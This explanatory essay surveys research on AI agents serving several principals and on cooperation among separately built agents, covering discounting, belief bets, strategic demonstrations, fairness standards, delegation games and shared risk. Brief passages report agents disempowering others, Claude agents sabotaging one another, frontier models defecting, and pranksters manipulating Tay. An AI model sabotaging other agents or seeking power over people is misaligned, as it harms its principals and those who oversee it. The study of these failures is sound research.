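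Eckersley also suspects that uncertainty would make powerful agents safer. He conjectures that an agent that is certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that one that is uncertain of its objective will not, unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proved neither claim. The second is doubtful, because money, computing power and control over other people are useful for many objectives, so an agent that doesn't know which objective is right may still seek them.

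## One agent serving several principals over time

A household robot that serves Ann and Ben for years has to combine their wishes every day. Its designer could fix the weights for a Harsanyi-style sum of their utilities at the start. Fixed weights can fail if Ann and Ben expect different things to happen or mislead the robot about what they want. Even when they are honest and agree about the facts, fixed weights can fail if one is more patient than the other.

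### Differing patience

Suppose that Ann has a discount factor of 0.9, Ben has one of 0.5, and both get the same reward from everything the robot does. With equal weights, the robot averages how much each of them cares about a reward at each step:

| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.427 |

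A single discount factor would make each figure the same fraction of the one before. Here the fraction rises from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.81, and it approaches Ann's factor of 0.9 as Ben's part of the average shrinks.

The robot may therefore make a plan that it later rejects. Suppose it can collect a reward of 75 in two steps' time or wait one more step for 100. At first it prefers to wait, since 100 × 0.427 is more than 75 × 0.53. Two steps later, if it recalculates from that point, it takes the 75, since 75 is more than 100 × 0.7. Its choice changes even though Ann always preferred to wait and Ben always preferred to take the 75.

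Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how an agent whose aims have different discount factors can keep putting off the plan it prefers. The agent divides its days between work and play, which could be the aims of two principals. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3 in total, playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.2, and playing forever is worth 1. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. It faces the same choice each day and makes the same plan, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the three options.

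Pitis proves that the trouble is general. If people's discount factors can differ, no combined preference that depends only on the current state meets all of these requirements:

- It satisfies the three assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem.
- What the group wants today for tomorrow is what it will want tomorrow, which economists call dynamic consistency.
- The rule handles any combination of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can make a difference.

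The proof uses two plans that Ann finds equally good and Ben doesn't. Only Ben's preferences then affect how the group compares them, so the group has to discount the future at Ben's rate. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that the group also has to discount at Ann's rate, which is impossible because the two rates differ.

An agent with some memory can keep to its plan by multiplying each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor after every step. In the example, work and play start with weights of 1, and after a day of play the weights are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. A second day of play followed by work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent starts work as planned. It has to remember only one number for each principal, not everything that has happened.

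*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, by Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), takes this further with two owners of a hotel. Each earns $3 million a year. They can expand at any time, which costs each of them $1 million in place of that year's income and raises their later income to $6 million a year each. The patient owner has a discount factor of 2/3 and the impatient one 1/3. Their discounted totals, in millions, are:

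| When they expand | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best compromise is to wait two years before expanding, although neither owner would choose that alone. An agent that forgot how long it had waited would postpone the expansion by two more years each year and never carry it out. If it instead tossed a weighted coin each year to decide whether to expand, its best expected sum would be about 13.7.

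Bahmani and colleagues prove that such an agent only needs to remember how many steps have passed. Their method first finds the best long-run strategy for the most patient principal, and considers the others, in order of patience, only to break ties. It then works backwards from a point after which departing from that strategy can't raise the sum. The impatient principals can change what the agent does only before that point. If the discount factors are close, the agent can take a long time to reach it. In one example, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it takes 762 steps.

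Adding the owners' totals involves a judgement about patience. An endless income of $3 million a year is worth 9 to the patient owner and 4.5 to the impatient one, so the patient owner has more to gain or lose and counts for more in the sum. If the agent rescaled the totals so that this income was worth the same to both, the best plan would be to wait three years. Pitis asks whether there might be an "objective" time preference that an agent should apply to everybody, and leaves the question open. Applying one would remove the impossibility, but it would override how people feel about waiting.

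Keeping to the original plan is also less fair than it looks. If Ann's discount factor is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5 and they start with equal weights, Ben's weight on the eleventh day is about 0.3% of Ann's. Ben accepts this on the first day because he hardly cares about the eleventh. But when the eleventh day arrives, he cares about it as much as he did about the first, and the robot gives his preferences almost no weight. Pitis considers this a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to settle a long-term policy, because everything the robot does later would be decided by the preferences people had on the first day.

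### Differing beliefs

People who expect different things can both gain from a bet. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what this means for a machine that two people own together. In an example from Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, a robot is about to share out a cake between its owners, here called Ann and Ben. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Ann is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green.

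If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Ann and a green one to Ben, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, although neither cares what colour the cake is. No fixed pair of weights produces that policy. The robot gives every cake to Ben if Ann's weight is less than a third, gives every cake to Ann if it is more than two thirds, and splits every cake if it is in between.

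The policy that both prefer is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for the other, as each judges it beforehand. Critch and Russell prove that a policy has this property exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(U₂)

P₁ is the probability that Ann's original beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given its actions, and E₁(U₁) is the utility she would now expect from the action. The other two terms are defined the same way for Ben. The agent judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and it shifts weight towards whoever predicted events better.

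Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights. Ann gives an event a 90% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and it happens. Multiplying each weight by the probability that person gave the event yields 0.45 for Ann and 0.15 for Ben, which rescale to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If they made the same predictions about a second event and it also happened, their weights would become 0.9 and 0.1. If the first event had not happened, Ann's weight would have been 0.125 and Ben's 0.875.

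The weights change according to Bayes' rule. In the proof, the agent behaves as if a coin toss had put it either in the world as Ann sees it, where only her utility counts, or in the world as Ben sees it, where only his does. Every observation is evidence about which world it is in. When Ann and Ben have the same beliefs, the evidence never favours either world, and the weights stay fixed as in Harsanyi's theorem. Small disagreements may shift the weights without changing what the agent does. If Ann and Ben were each only 60% sure of the colour they predicted, the weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split the cake.

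Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and put it on a simulated frozen lake with two goals. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five fails. When no moves failed, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised the first principal's weight by a quarter relative to the other's, and after eight in a row the agent turned round and went to goal 1. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had believed this was impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

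Desai and colleagues also simulated the reward the losing principal would expect at each point. It fell sharply when the agent turned away from goal 2 and collapsed immediately after the slip. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation".

The losing principal could still call the arrangement fair, just as someone who bets $100 on a football match and loses has no complaint. Both principals accepted the policy knowing each other's beliefs, and Critch and Russell assume that they have already heard each other out and still disagree. This argument is good when the principals are dividing a cake, but weaker when the weights govern somebody's medical care or safety, because being wrong about the weather doesn't reduce anyone's need for medicine. A rich principal can also buy better forecasts, and would then gain influence over matters unrelated to forecasting.

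Another reason to doubt the policy is that Ann and Ben agree on it only because at least one of them is mistaken. If the true chance of a red cake is q, Ann's real expectation from the bet is 30q and Ben's is 30(1 − q). These total 30, whereas splitting the cake gives them a total of 40. Whatever the true chance, the bet makes at least one of them worse off than an even split, and at 50% it makes both worse off. Pitis similarly points out that the result is poor for the group when the agent knows more than its principals, and suggests trying to bring their probabilities together first. If the agent has good evidence about the cake's colour, it should surely share that evidence before settling the bet.

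A peer reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues (NIPS, 2018) doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The same reviewer thought that people may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Another reviewer argued that principals have an interest in supplying an accurate model, which would remove the problem of cheating.

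This hope can fail in the cake example. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Ben reports his beliefs honestly, and Ann, who knows what he will report, claims to be only 50% sure of red. If the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1 and Ann still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, close enough for the robot to split the cake. Ann now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her real beliefs, up from 27. Ben expects 18, which is less than he would get without any bet.

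### Strategic reports

People can mislead an agent about their wishes as well as their beliefs. In an *assistance game*, a robot acts for a person whose preferences it must learn, for instance by watching what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people. A person who has the robot to themselves wants to teach it well, but when several people share it, each wants it to do more of what they like, and honest teaching may not achieve that.

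Suppose a robot will divide ten hours a week between the garden and the kitchen by copying the average of what Ann and Ben demonstrate. Ann would like eight hours in the garden and Ben four. If both demonstrate what they want, the robot spends six hours in the garden. Ben can get his four hours by demonstrating no gardening. Ann can respond by demonstrating ten hours, which brings the average to five, and neither can then get closer to what they want by changing their demonstration. The robot would have seen the same two demonstrations if Ann had wanted six hours, so it has learned very little about what either of them wants.

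Common learning methods work in a similar way, by matching average features of the demonstrations. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can quickly find the false demonstration that most benefits the person giving it, so we can't count on cheating being too difficult. Whether someone gains by lying depends on what the other people want. In a small grid world from the earlier paper, one simulated person did best by being honest when the other person had similar tastes, and by misleading the robot when their tastes were opposed.

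A different learning method wouldn't solve this by itself. A method is *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s to show that, when demonstrations have no consequences of their own, every straightforward method limits the robot to two possible courses of action, lets one person choose from a set of options, or picks at random between methods of these two kinds.

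One way around the theorem is to learn from demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. If Ben has to live with the kitchen he leaves uncleaned, he loses something by pretending to hate kitchens. Suppose three people vote on three options, the most popular wins, and ties are broken at random. Ben's utilities are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the other two people have voted for his second and third choices. If he votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to him on average, so he does better by voting for his second choice, which gives him 0.35. But if he votes by carrying out an option once himself, he also gets the utility of that option, so honesty gives him 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 and lying only 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. In this small example, voting by demonstration reduces the proportion of possible utilities that leave room for manipulation from a third to a ninth.

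People lose the incentive to give a false demonstration when they care enough about the reward they get during the demonstration itself. Fickinger and colleagues state that if rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, every method is straightforward once people care more than M times as much about their own demonstration as about what the robot does afterwards. When the robot acts only once, this holds because a false demonstration loses at least one point, which counts for more than M, and the robot's action can make up at most M.

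Repeating the demonstration has the same effect. A strategy that is honest in less than a share g of its turns is always worse than an honest one if the number of turns is above

R / ((1 − g) × D)

where R is the person's reward from their favourite option and D is the gap between that and the next best. With R = 0.5, D = 0.1 and g = 90%, fifty-one turns are enough. But this assumes that the robot then acts once. If it will act a thousand times on what it has learned, there is up to a thousand times as much to gain by lying, and the same reasoning requires more than 50,000 turns. For a robot that serves a household for years, a week of costly demonstrations is therefore weak protection.

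The consequences for what people say must also discourage pranks without discouraging honesty. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. They are probably right about the racism, but employees also hide honest complaints about their managers at work, so an agent that learned from their accounts would wrongly infer that they were content.

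Even honest demonstrations can leave out information the agent needs. Suppose Ann's utilities for three options are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total utility, 0.8, yet neither would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which gives people a reason to choose their next-best options in turn. This reveals the order of their preferences but not their strength.

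Raters who compare a chatbot's answers lose almost nothing by misreporting which one they prefer, so the theorem fully applies to them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can expect a better result for themselves by misreporting their preferences. It also defines a weaker version that allows a gain of up to ε. The weaker version may be all that is achievable in practice, but ε is then another threshold that someone has to set by deciding how much manipulation is tolerable.

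### Memory, renegotiation and fixed shares

An agent that remembers how it has treated people can make up for it later. Suppose a robot has time to clean one room a day, and Ann values a clean room at 10 and Ben at 9. If the robot always gives them equal weight, it will clean Ann's room every day. If it keeps a record of past turns, it can alternate. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Kumar and Yeoh, who found that enforcing fairness over a complete history makes the number of states an agent must handle grow without bound, and who proposed giving older allocations less weight. With a factor of 0.9 a day, a turn that Ben missed twenty days ago counts for 12% of one he missed today, so people lose most of their claim to compensation for turns they missed long ago.

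Keeping records about several people also raises privacy problems. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose memory is shared by several principals, tests whether an agent stays useful while respecting access limits and deletion requests. It found current designs brittle under realistic conditions. It doesn't test fairness, but privacy and fairness can conflict, since a robot that deletes Ben's history at his request may also delete its record of what it owes him.

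Renegotiation deals with outdated promises. Pitis suggests resetting the weights at regular intervals, or letting past weights fade gradually at a rate η. With η = 1 the first day's plan binds the agent forever, and with η = 0 the agent starts afresh at every step. In a test where the preference shifted from daily to occasional play over ten steps, the first day's planner scored 3.2 with η = 1, about 3.1 with η = 0.9 and 2.6 with η = 0. At 0.9 the planner lost only 3%, and the agent still ended up playing every tenth day. This looks like a good compromise, though the test is a single invented example.

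It works much less well for bets. If Ben can reopen the agreement as soon as he sees a red cake, Ann has no reason to accept the bet, and both are back at 20. Critch and Russell's own proposal likewise requires the principals to remain willing to uphold the contract once its bets are settled.

Giving each person a fixed share of the robot's time avoids both betting and bargaining. If the robot belongs to Ann on some days and to Ben on others, each can plan their own days with their own patience and beliefs. Neither gains by exaggerating, because each person's demonstrations affect only their own days. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, since only one person decides on any given day. However, fixed shares can miss good compromises. In the example with utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, taking turns gives each person 0.3 on average, while the middle option would give each 0.4 every day. Fixed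 shares also don't help the hotel owners, because they can't divide the decision to expand the hotel between different days.

There is little research so far on which of these arrangements people would accept. Desai and colleagues tested simulated principals on a frozen lake, and Bahmani and colleagues measured computing time on random problems. Ann and Ben could also combine betting and splitting. If they expect ten cakes and treat each cake as a separate bet, each person expects 270 from betting on all ten and 200 from splitting all ten. If they bet on five and split the other five, each expects 235, and someone who gets every colour wrong still ends up with 100. They would have to decide how many cakes to split before either knows who will need the protection.

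## Several agents built to different standards of acceptability

Ann and Ben could also buy a robot each instead of sharing one. They would then not need to agree on weights, bets or turns, because each robot would follow one person's standards. But if they live next door, the robots will still meet in the hallway and wait for the same lift, and Ben's robot can wake Ann. The conflict is now between the standards of two separate agents, whose makers may never have spoken to each other.

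### Agents with their own acceptable sets

*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) describes an agent that works out for itself which propositions about the world it can accept. The agent gives each value a weight and rates each proposition on each value. It accepts a proposition only if its rating on every value is at least as high as that value's weight.

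Suppose the two robots are considering when to make deliveries. They rate each time identically for quiet and speed, but Ann's robot requires at least 3 for quiet and 1 for speed, while Ben's requires 1 for quiet and 3 for speed:

| Delivery time | Quiet | Speed | Ann's robot | Ben's robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 1 | 3 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Midday | 3 | 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Early evening | 3 | 3 | Accepts | Accepts |

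The two sets overlap, so the robots can both deliver in the early evening. A high rating on one value can't make up for a low one on another, which Wyner and colleagues acknowledge is strict. The test is lax in another respect, because a proposition passes automatically on any value the agent hasn't rated. A robot with no rating for wheelchair access, for example, would not reject a plan for blocking a ramp.

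Agents still need a plan when the sets of propositions they accept overlap, because an agent can accept two propositions that can't both be true. Both robots might accept that Ann's robot has the lift at six o'clock, and also that Ben's has it then. If the sets don't overlap at all, each agent still acts to bring about what it accepts and get rid of what it rejects. Ben's robot could open a window for fresh air and Ann's could close it to keep out the noise, and they could repeat this indefinitely. Wyner and colleagues leave coordination between agents to later work.

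In *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019) give agents a way to coordinate. Each agent has a utility function and an *acceptability function*, which takes a combination of everyone's actions and returns true or false. An agent pursues its own highest utility if every agent finds the resulting combination acceptable. Otherwise it maximises a shared utility, such as the product of everyone's utilities, among the combinations that all of them accept. Without the acceptability functions, the agents would be in conflict whenever they couldn't all have their first choice, even if one agent's first choice meant a large loss for another.

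In their example, two cars reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. Car A takes 20 units of time to get through and car B takes 10:

| What happens | Car A's utility | Car B's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes first | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B goes first | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both cars drive, they crash, which has a utility of minus infinity for each. Suppose both find either order acceptable. Under the simple rule, each would choose to go first, and they would crash. Kampik and colleagues therefore add a version that looks for *Nash equilibria*, combinations of actions in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Among the acceptable equilibria, it picks the one with the highest product, so B goes first.

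If car A is taking someone to hospital and waiting is unacceptable for it, A goes first instead. But if waiting is unacceptable for both cars, neither order is acceptable. Kampik and colleagues treat unacceptable combinations as if they were impossible, and note that this implies there should always be an acceptable one. Their method therefore has no answer for the hardest case, where neither car can acceptably wait. Two real cars in that situation would either stop or collide.

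The method also requires each car to have access to the other's acceptability function and to measure utility on the same scale. One manufacturer could arrange this for its own cars, but two competitors would first have to agree on a standard, and they might disagree about what is fair.

### Two fair standards and no agreement

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study agents whose principals train them separately and then let them meet. Normative disagreement means disagreement over the principle for choosing among outcomes that would benefit everyone. In their simplest example, two agents have to choose the same one of two plans. I call the plans X and Y here only for convenience:

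| | Second agent chooses X | Second agent chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses X | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent chooses Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff. A utilitarian agent chooses X because its payoffs total 5, compared with 4 for Y. An egalitarian agent chooses Y because the worse-off party gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a fair coin between the plans is best by the Nash standard, because it gives the parties 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of these is 4.5, compared with 4 for either plan alone. If one agent is utilitarian and the other egalitarian, they choose different plans and both get nothing, although both would prefer either plan to getting nothing.

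The coin works only if both agents see the same toss. If each tosses its own coin, the tosses match half the time and the agents get 1.5 and 0.75 on average, so each does worse than under its less favourable plan.

Disagreement like this arises only when there is an asymmetry between the parties. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 under one plan and 2 and 3 under the other, choosing by a shared coin flip would give each party 2.5 on average, which would be acceptable under any impartial standard. Impartial standards can also rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11. The second option gives the second party one more point, but the total is lower, the inequality is greater and the worse-off party gets less. Once such demands are ruled out, the remaining disagreement is between standards that people can reasonably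 defend.

Stastny and colleagues tested how well separately trained agents cooperate in four environments:

| Environment | What makes it difficult | How separately trained agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Agents can gain by cheating | They typically cooperated |
| Coin Game, on a grid | Agents can gain by cheating | They typically cooperated |
| Repeated choice between X and Y | Agents can cooperate in more than one way | They lost a little with the same standard and a lot with different ones |
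| Bargaining version of the Coin Game | Both | They lost a little with the same standard and a lot with different ones |

The scoring gave full marks to any outcome that was best by at least one standard in the experiment, so the large losses don't come from judging one agent by the other's idea of fairness.

The experiments used two learning methods. In the first, a form of tit-for-tat, the designer chooses a welfare function and the agent learns a policy that maximises it, but switches to a punishing policy when the other agent departs from the plan. The second, LOLA, has no stated welfare function. Each agent learns while taking account of how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. In the repeated choice between X and Y, different training runs of LOLA settled on different plans, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. An agent can therefore end up with a standard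 of fairness that nobody chose, and its principal may discover this only when it meets an agent with a different one.

In the bargaining Coin Game, disagreement also led to punishment. Both agents must move onto a "cooperation" coin together to collect it. Doing this every time gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more. An egalitarian agent that gets the smaller share will sometimes take a different coin for itself to make the payoffs more equal. The tit-for-tat agent classified some of these moves as cheating and punished them, although the other agent was following an impartial standard.

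### Agents that can switch standard

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give an agent several permitted standards. The agent starts with one and picks again at random if the other agent seems to be following a different permitted standard. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. If both agents permit the utilitarian and egalitarian standards and pick at random until they match, they spend one round mismatched on average. In the experiments, agents using this method earned payoffs close to the best achievable and failed to coordinate only when they had no permitted standard in common.

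But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that permits both standards will end up following the egalitarian one whenever it meets an agent that permits nothing else. The effect on the principals' incentives is clear if they choose in advance whether to build a flexible agent. Ignoring the rounds lost at the start, and assuming that two flexible agents settle on each plan equally often, the average payoffs are:

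| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on Y |
|---|---|---|
| First agent is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First agent insists on X | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal does better with a stubborn agent if the other principal's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. The principals now face the same problem their agents did, since each wants the other to give way and both lose if neither does. The first company to announce that its agent will never compromise may gain the most, but that is not evidence that its standard is fairer.

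Flexibility is still worth having when a principal doesn't know which agents its own will meet, because some agreement is better than none. A principal can limit the exploitation by making its agent pick its preferred standard more often, but the agent is then less able to reach agreement with agents that prefer a different one. The experiments also gave the agents full knowledge of each other's rewards. Real negotiators have reasons to hide their rewards, so an agent may be unable to tell someone with a different idea of fairness from someone who is cheating.

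### When every agent is loyal to its principal

An agent can represent its principal perfectly and still contribute to a poor result for everyone. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies cases where several principals each delegate to their own agent. It distinguishes problems of *control*, where an agent fails to act as its principal wants, from problems of *cooperation*, where agents fail to work well together. Either kind can arise from the agents' goals or their abilities.

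In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 2 if it has the beach road to itself. If both take the same road, congestion reduces their scores to 3 each on the motorway or 0 each on the beach road. Assuming these scores also match what the passengers want, the motorway is better for each car and its passenger whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway, each passenger would average 4. Making either car more loyal to its passenger wouldn't help, because both are already perfectly loyal.

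The loss can be much larger. Suppose two agents each get 99 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while an agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 100 and leaves the partner with 0. Each agent does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1, losing 98% of the range between the worst and best payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%, even when each agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and always makes its best individual choice.

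Agents with very similar interests can fail in the same way. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they have nearly the same interest in naming high numbers. Yet each gains by going one lower than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, nearly all the possible welfare is lost even as the agents' interests become almost identical.

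If the agents learn to cooperate perfectly, the result will be Pareto-optimal for their principals, but it may not have the highest total utility, because the agents may weight the principals differently than the principals' own utilities imply. In the earlier choice between X and Y, if the second agent records its principal's utilities on a scale three times as large, the agents' totals are 4 + 3 = 7 for X and 2 + 6 = 8 for Y. They therefore choose Y, although X has the higher total for the principals. It is thus as important for two companies' agents to use comparable scales as for each agent to be aligned, and neither company can check the scales alone.

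Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose when agents were better aligned with their principals, had more closely matched interests, were better at pursuing their goals, or cooperated better. Alignment mattered more than ability in these small games, where coordinating is fairly easy.

This analysis measures success by average utility, which is one of the standards in dispute. An egalitarian principal would see the choice of Y as a success, not a failure to match the scales. Sourbut and colleagues say their concepts don't depend heavily on this measure of welfare. That seems true of the motorway example, where taking turns is better for both passengers, but not of the choice between X and Y.

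### Acceptable risks that add up

Agents can also produce an unacceptable result without interacting at all. Imagine a hospital where ten companies each operate one robot, and each company accepts a 1% risk per year that its robot will injure a patient. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one injury is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Every company has stayed within its limit, but a hospital that would accept a total risk of 1% faces nearly ten times that risk. To keep the total at 1%, each robot's risk would have to be about 0.1%.

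The total matters most if the same patients encounter all ten robots. If the robots work in ten different hospitals, each patient still faces a risk from only one, and the 9.6% matters mainly to a regulator or an insurer. The calculation also changes if the risks aren't independent. If all the robots run the same software and always fail in the same year, the chance of at least one injury is only 1%, but ten injuries happen at once. The expected number of injuries is 0.1 a year either way, so a limit on the chance of any injury would favour identical robots, while a hospital that could treat only a few emergencies at once might prefer varied ones.

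Some harms can't be divided into individual risks. Suppose a corridor stays passable with one parked robot but not with two, and three robots park there. If any one of them had stayed away, the other two would still have blocked it. A side-effect penalty that compares each robot's behaviour with inaction would therefore penalise none of them for the blockage, even though a patient on a trolley can't get past.

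A company can keep its own robot's risk low but can't see or control the total risk, so someone else has to enforce the shared limit. The hospital is the natural candidate for the robots working there, because it can count them, compare their records and refuse to admit an eleventh. On public roads, only a city or a regulator has similar powers. It is less clear that anyone has such powers over software agents that operate across borders.

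Keeping to the limit also means dividing it among the robots. Equal shares are simple to check, but a robot that carries blood for transfusions may deserve a larger share than one that delivers newspapers. If the hospital gives out shares in order of arrival, the first companies can use up the whole allowance before a safer or more useful robot arrives. Patients also have an interest in these decisions, since they bear the risk in a way that the companies and the hospital do not.

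### Measuring disagreement in a population

A regulator that oversees many agents might want to know how often their aims will clash. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, adapt a model of public controversy, or *contention*, to groups that can include people and AI agents. They measure misalignment as the probability that two randomly selected members of the group have incompatible goals. If every goal rules out every other, this is

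misalignment = Σ 2 × n₁ × n₂ / (n × (n − 1))

where n is the size of the group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of agents with two different goals, and the sum covers every pair of goals. The score is highest when the goals are evenly spread. In a large population it then approaches one half for two goals and three quarters for four.

The formula can be applied to standards of fairness to calculate how often agents will have a normative disagreement. With 70 utilitarian and 30 egalitarian agents, two agents picked at random have different standards 42% of the time. If they face the choice between X and Y and can't switch standards, they get nothing in 42% of meetings. With 90 agents of one kind and 10 of the other, the figure falls to 18%.

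Principals then have a reason to copy whichever standard is common. If agents are equally likely to be in either position, two utilitarian agents average 2.5 each and two egalitarian agents average 2. In the population of 70 utilitarian and 30 egalitarian agents, a utilitarian agent averages about 1.75 per meeting and an egalitarian one about 0.6. If fewer than about 44% of agents were utilitarian, egalitarian agents would average more. A standard could therefore spread because it was popular early on, regardless of its merits.

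Kierans and colleagues also allow goals to conflict partially and let each agent assign weights to different areas of life. In one example, a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system have a misalignment score of 0.09 for groceries, where all three benefit from quick and convenient orders. The score for household items is 0.42, because the system encourages impulse purchases that the customer regrets. These scores are more informative than calling the system aligned or misaligned, but Kierans and colleagues supplied the weights and degrees of conflict themselves.

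An overall score can hide the conflict that matters most. In another of their examples, self-driving cars and pedestrians can conflict in eight areas, including collisions with pedestrians, red lights and appropriate speed. With equal numbers of cars and pedestrians and complete conflict in every area, the formula gives about 0.35 for collisions but only about 0.11 overall, because the average includes seven areas that pedestrians care about much less.

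The method also multiplies each conflict by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, so a conflict scores zero if either agent doesn't care about it. A company indifferent to noise would have no misalignment over noise with the neighbours it keeps awake. The problem would register only if someone described the area as "night deliveries", which the company does care about. The model doesn't account for power either. If 99 agents agree and one doesn't, the score is only 2%, even if that one controls the electricity supply. The score is useful for finding where agents disagree, but not for deciding how much disagreement is acceptable.

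### How current models treat one another

The agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments were small and followed rules or learned in simple games. Language models now direct other models, review their work and share computing resources with them. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) summarises several recent experiments on whether such agents cooperate. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) found that models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but coordinated poorly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models defected unless they had mechanisms such as contracts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that groups of its Claude agents sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted.

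These results fit the theory fairly well, since a contract lets agents settle on one plan before either acts. But the results mainly concern whether agents cooperate and what they do when their objectives conflict. They don't establish whether two language models with different ideas of a fair division could agree on a division.

Cassel and colleagues measured how much consideration models appear to show for each other. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in seven settings. In one, an agent has filled a shared queue with its own computing jobs when another agent arrives and can't run anything. In another, an agent manages a subordinate agent that is receiving hostile comments on its code. Claude showed consideration in 38% of cases on average, and the other models in 27% to 32%.

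The averages hide large differences between settings. Grok was the most willing to give up places in the queue but almost never comforted a subordinate. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted subordinates in 43% of cases but supported a struggling equal in only 14%. How a model treats others in one role is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat them in another.

Claude and Gemini also showed more consideration for models of their own family, while Grok showed less for other Grok models. To test whether the other agent's behaviour explained this, Cassel and colleagues changed only the name Claude saw for that agent. In a setting where Claude could share resources, it did so 51% of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude, and 15% of the time with a Claude model labelled as GPT. Only the label, not the actual model, had a significant effect.

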